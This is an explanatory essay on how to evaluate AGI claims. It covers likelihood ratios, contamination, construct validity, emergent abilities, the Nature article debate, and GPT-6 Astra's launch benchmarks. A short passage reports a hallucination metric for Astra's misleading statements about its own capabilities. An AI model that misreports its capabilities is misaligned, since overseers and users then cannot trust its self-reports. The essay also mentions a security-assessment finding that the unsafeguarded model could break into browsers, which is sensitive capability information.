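where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. A ratio of 1 means that the result should not change anyone's mind. A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds that the system has general ability by four.

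To estimate the denominator of the ratio, you have to consider how a system without general ability could have got the same result. It might have seen the questions in training, or have a narrow skill that is enough for this test. The numbers in the following example are invented. Before any testing, you think there is a 20% chance that a system has general ability, a 40% chance that its developer trained it on published exam questions, and a 40% chance that it has learned law and little else. The table shows how likely each result is under each explanation, and what you should believe after seeing that result alone.

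| Result | If general ability | If contamination | If narrow legal skill | Likelihood ratio | New chance of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a published law exam | 90% | 90% | 80% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Passes a newly written law exam | 90% | 20% | 80% | 1.8 | 31% |
| Learns the rules of an invented legal system and applies them | 80% | 10% | 30% | 4 | 50% |

A system with general ability would very probably pass the published exam, but the exam is almost worthless as evidence. The task with the invented legal system is the most informative, even though such a system is more likely to fail it than any other task.

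Passing more exams strengthens the evidence for general ability only when the new exams rule out explanations that the earlier ones left open. If a system that passed a law exam also passes published exams in medicine, history and engineering, you can nearly rule out a narrow legal skill. But contamination explains all of these passes as well as general ability does. If you initially thought contamination was twice as likely as general ability, the chance of general ability can't rise above one in three, however many published exams the system passes.

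People often ask how well a test result fits the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence, but not how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were false. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a form of confirmation bias among researchers. One of its examples is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves hard geometry problems and that the company called a milestone towards AGI. Programs based on logical inference, a line of work that began in the 1950s, could already prove the theorems of Euclidean geometry without a language model. Success at geometry is therefore quite likely even without general ability.

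Contamination is harder for outsiders to assess, as Marcus complained about GPT-4. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) called it impossible to tell, without access to the training data, whether a model had learned an underlying function or was retrieving answers from memory. That was too pessimistic, because some answers cannot have been in the training data. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved before. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A system with only mathematical talent might still have found the proof, so the result is much better evidence against memorisation than against narrowness.

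### Whether a test measures what it is named after

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The "construct" is that ability, such as reasoning or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that a high score on an intelligence benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. It reviews 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and offers a checklist for designing better benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tries to measure the problem numerically.

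Psychologists have several ways to check construct validity. People who do well on one planning test should also do well on others, and their scores should predict how well they plan outside the laboratory. Changes irrelevant to planning, such as renaming the characters in a puzzle, should not affect the scores. If renaming them sharply lowers a model's score, the test was partly measuring whether the wording was familiar.

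A test can also miss an ability that appears only partly in writing. According to a comment on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested explanation is that models learn from published decisions, while judges, particularly on appeal courts, often have decisive reasons they never write down. If so, a written law exam could measure knowledge of legal texts quite well but judgment poorly.

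A single score for a broad ability can hide the same kind of problem. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into separate abilities and found that models with better overall scores were not always better at each one. GPT-6 Astra did worse than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, so a high overall score for perception would not show that a model could count. For 61.8% of the counting questions, no model gave the right answer. When very different models all fail the same questions, the most likely explanation is a shared weakness, although faulty questions could produce the same pattern.

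### Meaningful patterns inside a model

Some researchers look inside a model instead of relying on its answers. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark reported that language models had learned maps of the world. They gave models, including Meta's Llama-2, the names of places and recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes input. They fitted a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts each place's latitude and longitude from those numbers. The result was widely shared online, and people took it as evidence that the models understood the world instead of imitating text about it.

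Altmeyer and colleagues asked whether systems that nobody considers intelligent would produce similar results. From the same list of places, they kept those in the ten countries ranked highest in world football. They added random noise to the coordinates, mixed in many columns of random numbers and fed everything to a small, untrained neural network. A probe fitted to some of the places still recovered a rough map of the others.

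This shows that a successful probe doesn't prove that a network has learned anything. But the untrained network received noisy coordinates as part of its input, whereas Llama-2 received text. Wikipedia contains many coordinates and clues to them, so Llama-2 had probably seen the relevant information too, but unlike the untrained network, it had to connect that information with place names.

Their next example used principal component analysis, the method Krakauer used on benchmark scores, instead of a neural network. They applied it to the daily interest rates on US government bonds of different lengths. The first two components closely followed the average interest rate and the gap between ten-year and three-month rates. Economists use such gaps to predict growth and recessions. The method finds these components by simple algebra, and no economist thinks it understands the economy.

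The most convincing experiment used FOMC-RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained to classify sentences from the US central bank by whether they favoured high or low interest rates. Altmeyer and colleagues fitted probes that predicted inflation from the model's activations. For most inflation indicators, the probes did better on average than a simple forecast based on past values, though not by a statistically reliable margin. One could have described this result as a spark of economic understanding.

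The researchers then imitated the bank's language in sentences about growing and shrinking numbers of birds, including one about the danger of "dovelation". The probe predicted higher inflation when the number of birds was growing and lower inflation when it was shrinking, so it was apparently responding largely to the wording. The effect was somewhat weaker for birds than for prices, so the model may have distinguished slightly between the two.

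These patterns have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of AGI, because very simple systems produce them too. The experiments don't show that large models lack useful internal maps. A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers can change the internal numbers and see whether the answers change accordingly. If moving Paris to Spain on the internal map made the model give directions through Madrid, that would show that the model uses the map to answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025, since updated), reports that studies are beginning to provide this kind of evidence for a handful of abilities. Even a map that the model uses would be evidence of only one ability, and AGI requires many.

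### Abilities that appear suddenly

Another supposed sign of general intelligence is an ability that appears suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that got 1% of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Such a jump can look as though the model has gone from imitating arithmetic to understanding it.

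Three Stanford researchers proposed a simpler explanation in 2023. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jump often comes from the scoring rule, as in the arithmetic test that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig described. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors in different digits are independent, then

P(all L digits right) = pᴸ.

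Suppose a task requires a five-digit answer, and the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90% as models grow. If errors are independent, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden gain. But the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement looked smooth. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, so they already had some of the ability. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. The researchers also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing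 networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that larger models perform better, but that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

The paper shows convincingly how misleading a scoring rule can be, but later research doesn't support the stronger idea that all sudden gains are illusions. Berti and colleagues point out that counting wrong digits is a strange way to judge arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, so an answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also consider the paper's threshold for emergence in BIG-Bench too strict. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, well below the threshold of 100.

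A smooth score can also improve when the ability doesn't. Suppose a model answering two-option questions always puts 90% on the first option. If each option is right half the time, the model's average squared error is 0.41. A second model that always gives each option 50% has a lower error, 0.25, but is no better at telling which option is right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The paper also reports that, in models trained for the study with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, some abilities still appeared abruptly under smooth measures once the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

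Chance in training explains part of the disagreement. Developers set a model's internal numbers at random before training, and different starting numbers can lead to different results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on small models that, at each size, differed only in random factors like this. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly couldn't. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful group. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see the ability rise suddenly or gradually, depending on luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar random jumps during the training of models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The jumps came when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for a given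 task.

Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, using two sets of published results with 1,186 and 4,569 models. Single models could still change suddenly, because if each acquires an ability at a different point, the average over thousands of models will rise gradually. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

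The dispute has less bearing on AGI than it seems to. A model that gets 80% of additions right can add equally well whether its predecessors improved suddenly or gradually. The speed of improvement matters for forecasts, because people have less warning of an ability that appears abruptly. It also matters when people judge progress by all-or-nothing marks. On the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues, part of GPT-5's large gain over GPT-4 in on-the-spot reasoning could come from steady improvement that reached several pass marks.

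### Getting easy questions right every time

The right scoring rule depends on what the answer is for. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but someone who relies on an answer usually needs all of it to be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a stricter rule than most benchmarks do. It tests how consistently models can do things that nearly everyone finds easy.

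The exam has 544 questions in text or in text and pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that a model can't pass by getting lucky on one version. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and measured how often each was right on a single try, at least once in four tries, and every time across repeated tries and variants.

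The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required only one success in each family, these models scored 100%. When they required consistent success, the average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best of these scores.

Most of this fall follows arithmetically from the stricter rule. A model that is right 96% of the time, with errors at random, will get four questions in a row right 85% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time will do so 92% of the time. The rule therefore made a small error rate in the best models easier to see, rather than uncovering a new kind of failure. That error rate matters in long jobs. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a job of 100 easy steps without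 a mistake only about 5% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors.

The exam is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can't show how often models fail at easy things in general, because its questions were selected for failures. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted each failure to have "Shock Value", meaning that it should look absurd for such a capable system.

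Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning before answering helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols. This suggests that the models often fail to recognize what is in the picture. If they recognized it but drew the wrong conclusion, longer reasoning should help more.

These results are most useful for judging a claim that a system can do everything AGI requires, but not dependably. The five best models fit that description on this exam. They don't necessarily fit it elsewhere, since *HumanSightBench* includes many counting questions that no model got right. A fair comparison would also hold people to the same rule. An attentive adult occasionally miscounts mugs, and few people would get every question right on every attempt.

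If an adult couldn't name the colours on a neon sign, a doctor would suspect colour blindness or brain damage, because in people this ability nearly always accompanies others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, instead expect AI to combine abilities far above human level with others far below it, in patterns unfamiliar to us. If they are right, one absurd failure is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, and one brilliant success is weak evidence that it has the abilities that usually accompany such success in people.

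### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues, four academics who said in February 2026 that AGI had arrived, base their argument on how people judge one another's intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, under which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. This requires breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. They don't set an exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. People are clear examples of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it.

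Much of the article argues against requirements that the authors consider unfair, of which Johnson lists four. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or mastery of every subject, since no human has that. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability. Each point seems right. People who deny that a system is an AGI because it sometimes gets facts wrong would, by the same standard, have to deny that humans are generally intelligent.

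We judge whether other people are intelligent by observing them. We "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", as Chen and colleagues write in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and they think the same should apply to machines.

They arrange the evidence in three tiers of increasing difficulty:

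- The Turing-test tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier includes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

In February 2026, they judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the superhuman tier, because hardly any people reach it. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models have already provided.

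The tiers get harder, but a harder test doesn't necessarily exclude more explanations for a good result. Olympiad problems are new each year, so they are much better than published exams at ruling out memorised answers. But developers can train models intensively in mathematics, science and coding, so a model may have become an expert in those fields without becoming equally good at others. None of the three tiers requires a system to learn an ordinary office job over several weeks. Most people would find that easier than an olympiad, but it would be better evidence of general ability.

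### The strongest objections that the article answers

The article replies to ten objections. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them and so must fail at new problems. Models have since learned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and helped prove theorems that nobody had proved before, which is evidence against that prediction. A commenter on Leiter Reports defends a narrower version, in which models only interpolate between examples they have seen and never extrapolate beyond them. Another commenter replies that with data as complex as language, almost any new input lies outside the known examples, so the distinction may no longer be useful. To make the objection testable, its supporters should name in advance a task that the theory says a model can't do.

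A better objection is that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is a good reply if the question is how well someone plays chess, but an employer who wants to teach both players a new game would have good reason to prefer the faster learner. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so under his definition the need for more data does count against the models. The evidence has changed since February, because Astra needed fewer actions than the median human finisher on most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games. However, its training still used an enormous amount of data.

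Another objection is that current models lack agency. Chen and colleagues accept that these models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually start only when a user gives them a task. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers every question accurately but never speaks first. They argue that we would call this system intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require autonomy. In a comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that general intelligence might require the ability to form new goals in response to new situations. The dispute is partly about definitions, since an oracle could meet a definition based on answering questions but not the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy.

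Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body reflects a bias towards humans, since we would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Daniel Story objects on Daily Nous that their own definition of general intelligence is based on the tasks that *humans* can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien could be intelligent without meeting the definition. Chen and colleagues could solve this by excluding movement from the list of cognitive tasks, as several other definitions do. They would then need to say which other human abilities they exclude and why, since otherwise they could exclude any task that a model fails.

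The article also says that models' invented facts don't disqualify them, because people have false memories and state them confidently. People do, but they can often tell what they don't know. A commenter on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions lie outside their expertise, and thinks a model's errors are much harder to predict. Testers can check whether a system can identify the limits of its knowledge by asking how confident it is in each answer and comparing its confidence with its accuracy.

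### People and machines are not equal black boxes

The most important reply to the *Nature* argument's comparison with people is that we know a great deal about other people, even though we can't see inside their heads. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that when a person answers a hard question without a phone, it is relevant evidence that a normal human brain produced the answer. You know from your own case what answering such a question involves, and other people are built like you. A language model isn't, so its answer doesn't justify the same conclusion.

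Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. In an ordinary grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that something is an apple. But if you knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations, it would be sensible to use a stricter test.

Suppose a person passes a published law exam in a supervised hall. Hardly anyone could do that by memorising every published exam without understanding any law, so the chance of a pass without general ability might be 1%. If the chance with general ability is 90%, the likelihood ratio is 90. For the language model in the invented example above, which got the same score on the same exam, the ratio was 1.06. Chen and colleagues are right that we should use the same rules of inference for people and machines, but those rules can lead to different conclusions when explanations other than general ability are more likely for one than for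 the other.

Test results from a machine differ most from a person's as evidence when the answers could be in the training data. Testers can reduce this difference by using new problems, keeping them private and checking whether the system learns something invented for the test, and developers can disclose the training data. As they rule out explanations other than general intelligence, the machine's results become more like a person's as evidence. Maudlin's objection is then a reason to demand better tests of machines than we use for people, but not to ignore the results.

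Maudlin argues that output alone can never show that a system is intelligent, because a look-up table listing a suitable reply to every possible message would produce intelligent conversation without any intelligence. The example does show that behaviour and intelligence are different things, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from real systems, because nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, while the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

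Maudlin replies that the size of the table doesn't matter, because it was only meant to make a conceptual point. He adds that language models now prove that an unintelligent system can produce good output without being so large, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

In a related complaint on Leiter Reports, one commenter notes that models have far more memory, data and energy than any person, and compares the *Nature* argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, matching its path to a bird's and announcing that "we achieved flight". The comparison is fair to a system that copes only with situations its builders prepared for, since a cannonball can't change direction. It is less fair to a system that adapts to new tasks, since an aeroplane flies even though it uses far more energy than a bird.

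### From general intelligence to AGI

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects more to the question Chen and colleagues ask than to their argument. They begin with general intelligence and then switch to "artificial general intelligence", as if the two were the same. Magnus thinks that "AGI" suggests much more, such as the robot C-3PO from *Star Wars*, and that people often use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". Chen and colleagues distinguish AGI from superintelligence, but many readers will still take the term to mean more than general intelligence.

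Magnus also says that people adopted the term "AGI" recently, because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all machine learning. That isn't how the term began, but the objection doesn't depend on its history. Someone can accept that a system has broad and fairly strong abilities and still deny that it can replace an employee, run a laboratory or do other things that many people expect of an AGI.

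His other point is that human-level intelligence consists of many related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. This fits the evidence about jagged profiles. The informal definition in the *Nature* article requires a system to do "almost all" human cognitive tasks, but the tiers of evidence include only some of them. Concluding that a system meets the definition therefore requires assuming that if it can do those tasks, it can do most of the others. That assumption is reasonable for people, whose abilities tend to go together, but less so for models, which can be excellent at mathematics and unable to store new memories.

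### Whether the argument begs the question

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects more fundamentally that the *Nature* article defines intelligence in a way that assumes its conclusion. If a "cognitive" task is one that requires intelligence, then defining intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks is circular. He also considers the definition too broad because it doesn't separate real intelligence from imitation. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite, or fool's gold, is yellow too.

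The circularity objection is right about the short definition, but the problem is easy to fix. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid it by listing abilities and tests. We can check whether a system can do arithmetic without first deciding whether arithmetic requires intelligence. The comparison with gold is a more serious objection. Chemists can distinguish gold from pyrite because they know what gold is made of. The *Nature* article assumes that intelligence depends on what a system can do, whatever its material, and anyone who rejects that assumption can reject the conclusion.

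Feser thinks we already know that AI only imitates intelligence, because computers respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meaning. He compares a language model to a stage magician, whose tricks we know aren't magic, however impressive they are, because the methods are ordinary. He considers it a conceptual truth about how computers work that their intelligence is only imitated, so he denies that real and imitated intelligence are competing explanations to be weighed against the evidence.

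Feser's argument begs the question too, but against machine intelligence. We can dismiss the magician because we know that sleight of hand isn't magic, but there is no agreed account of which physical processes produce intelligence. A neuron also responds only to the physical properties of the signals that reach it, so Feser needs a further argument to show that brains can have something that computers can't. Imitating a process can also amount to carrying it out. A program that simulates adding two numbers has added them, although a simulated storm makes nothing wet. The two sides disagree about whether reasoning is more like addition or more like a storm.

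Readers of Feser's article asked whether he thought there was any specific task a computer could never do. One commenter answered on his behalf that no performance, however impressive, would amount to thinking. If that is his view, the disagreement is about the second inference, from doing tasks to having intelligence, and no benchmark can settle it. The disagreement does not affect the first inference, from test results to what a system can do, so an employer or safety regulator who wants to know what a system will be able to do can accept everything Feser says and still need the test results.

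### Which objections matter for a partial AGI

If "partial AGI" means that a system has reached human level in some of the required abilities, the black-box objection is the most important one. It applies to each ability separately, so an excellent result in mathematics doesn't strengthen a weak test of social understanding. Someone who claims that a system has reached human level in six out of ten abilities needs six results that contamination and narrow training can't easily explain.

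Magnus's idea of intelligence as a tangle supports claims of partial AGI, because it implies that a system can have some strands of human intelligence and lack others. His complaint about the slide to "AGI" is a reason to publish the list of abilities along with the label. Feser's objection doesn't help distinguish partial from complete AGI, because if a computer can only imitate intelligence, it doesn't have even part of it.

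The *Nature* argument gives limited support to claims of *partial* AGI. Chen and colleagues' definition allows a generally intelligent system to have gaps, as people do, so a system that someone else calls partial may already meet it in full. Anyone who calls that system partial is using a stricter definition, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and has to show how the system performs under it.

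## A worked judgement: GPT-6 Astra

Brockman and Huang both linked AGI to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but they did not make the same claim, and Brockman made several.

### What Brockman and Huang said

At the press briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created. "I think it's going to be about this time", he said, adding that "it might be about this model", as Information Age quotes him. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the launch, reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI no longer played a part in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.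 The press simplified these remarks. Constantin (2026), for example, is headlined *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

The personal statement means that AGI exists now. The remark about looking back is closest to calling Astra the ancestor of a later AGI, because it leaves the judgement to people who will know what came next. It goes slightly further by suggesting that they will call Astra, or something close to it, the first AGI and not just a forerunner. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compares the remark to saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era, and notes that such a claim is harder to falsify than saying that Astra passed a test.

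Brockman was even vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. No result for Astra alone could count against that. It could help to ask a few thousand people what an AGI must be able to do and then test Astra on those abilities, but nobody seems to have done this.

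Earlier in 2026 he had been more specific. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a summary of a podcast interview, quotes him as expecting, within a couple of years, an AGI that is still jagged but can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. The publisher's own article, Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, also quotes him as saying that text models are "going to go to AGI". He used none of these details at the launch, though they provide most of what a testable claim needs: a rough date, a technical feature that the later AGI should share with today's models, and a definition that testers can apply to Astra now.

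Huang said "AGI has arrived", without calling it early or partial. He had already told an interviewer in March, "We've achieved AGI", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, unless Huang had adopted a stricter definition in the meantime. TechSpot thought he sounded both times as if he were trying to sell more chips. Investors didn't care, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Neither observation is much evidence about Astra, since someone trying to sell chips can still be right and share prices depend on expected profits.

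### Proposed tests, and the ones Astra has taken

Neither man had given a definition, so the AGI Society went back to tests that researchers had proposed over more than seventy years. Its comparison of 10 September includes Turing's Imitation Game, psychological tests, Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test, DeepMind's levels and several less well-known tests. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test places a system in a series of automatically generated environments and measures how well it adapts, whatever its speed. The list also includes Atari games, robot arms and the crash rates of driverless cars.

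ARC Prize, an outside body, had run one of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, on Astra itself. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the Society relied on evidence about earlier GPT models. It noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Some of the gaps are unsurprising. Astra has no body, so it can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A good crash record would be evidence of only one ability, since a system that drives more safely than people may be unable to write a sentence.

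Using an older model's results is reasonable when nothing better exists, because developers usually try to keep what worked, but they may not succeed. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Astra would probably do about as well as GPT-4.5 did in the Imitation Game, but a new trial would be cheap.

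### Astra's scores in mathematics and office work

OpenAI published several dozen scores with the launch. The table gives those most relevant to breadth, as first published. The last column shows the best score OpenAI listed for any Anthropic model.

| Kind of task | Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
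| Using a computer | OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Using a computer | Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Office automation | AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Data science | OpenAI's internal tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Difficult academic questions, with tools | Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% | Not given | 65.0% |

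Astra leads by a wide margin in mathematics and office automation but only narrowly in computer use, though it took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave Astra 61 points, the same as its predecessor and five fewer than Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

These scores are good for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how the model compares with people, because OpenAI's table has no human scores. Few people could solve any of the FrontierMath problems, so 97.6% is clearly far above what an ordinary adult would score. The 41.4% on AutomationBench is much harder to interpret without knowing how an office worker would do.

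Some of the strongest evidence of expert ability is not in the table. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 186 apart. The best proven limit had been 246 for over a decade, and the mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered it to 240. Expert-led security assessments also found that Astra, without its safeguards, could break into well-protected web browsers through previously unknown flaws.

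**Changes after publication** make some of the figures harder to use. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures. Astra's "hallucination rate" went from 4.2% to 2% on the first day and later returned to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. A security score for GPT-5.6 Sol doubled to 11.5%, and two health scores for Anthropic's models rose.

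OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. Variation of that size doesn't quite explain a fall of nearly ten points. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a score, which would be easy to do. The revisions did not all favour Astra, and none affected its scores for mathematics, computer use or office work.

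OpenAI reports the best score from any of the reasoning levels it tried, a less conspicuous choice that may matter more. Its draft for journalists gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave 99.9%. Those are ARC Prize's results for two different reasoning levels, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher one. The switch makes no difference this close to the maximum, but on a test where scores vary by chance, choosing the best of six runs makes a model look better than it is.

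Hallucination rates also depend on the test. OpenAI's 4.2% seems to measure misleading statements by Astra about its own capabilities. On Artificial Analysis's test of general knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for the previous model. The 4.2% seems to meet the 5% limit that Hendrycks and colleagues set for made-up facts, but it comes from a different test.

### Results that belong to other systems

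Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the famous question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said that an internal model, more capable than Astra, had found the proof, so the discovery isn't evidence for Astra. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check, and verified it.

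The AGI Society rightly treats finding the proof and formalising it as different achievements. Finding it is evidence about the internal model, while formalising it, which is itself impressive, is evidence about Astra. The internal model's proof slightly supports Brockman's claim if he meant that AGI was created "about this time", but not if he meant that Astra is AGI. The same is true of the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came from Anthropic's Claude.

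Results from other systems can easily be mistaken for Astra's. Huxiu writes that GPT-6 can work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was also about 12 hours, so the figures may belong to that model. Huxiu also mentions a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved time off too readily, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Astra had been out for a week when the article appeared, so it can't have been responsible for most of that loss.

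Even a comparison of two correct scores can mislead in this way. Many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two models had run in different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

Almost any checklist becomes easier to satisfy if one can combine the best results of several systems. A collection of narrow programs, each excellent at one thing, would then look like a general intelligence. The next test includes a rule to prevent this.

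### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

On launch day, Marcus challenged OpenAI to try Astra on ten tasks from a bet he had made with Brundage in December 2024. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage should have been about 91% confident of winning. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

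A panel of judges will decide. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The judges should consider whether a task is feasible, even if no company has attempted it. The two men left out robotics.

The table compares each task with the evidence about Astra up to December 2026. "Untested" means that no published trial is similar enough to the task to show whether Astra can do it.

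| Task | Evidence about Astra | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters without inventing anything | No published trial | Untested |
| Do the same for new novels, including what the text only implies | Near-perfect at finding details in very long texts, but no trial of understanding | Untested |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts | No published trial | Untested |
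| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Matched people on ARC-AGI-3's small games; no trial on a wide range of ordinary ones | Untested |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing a case | Praise from a legal software company, but no count of invented cases | Untested |
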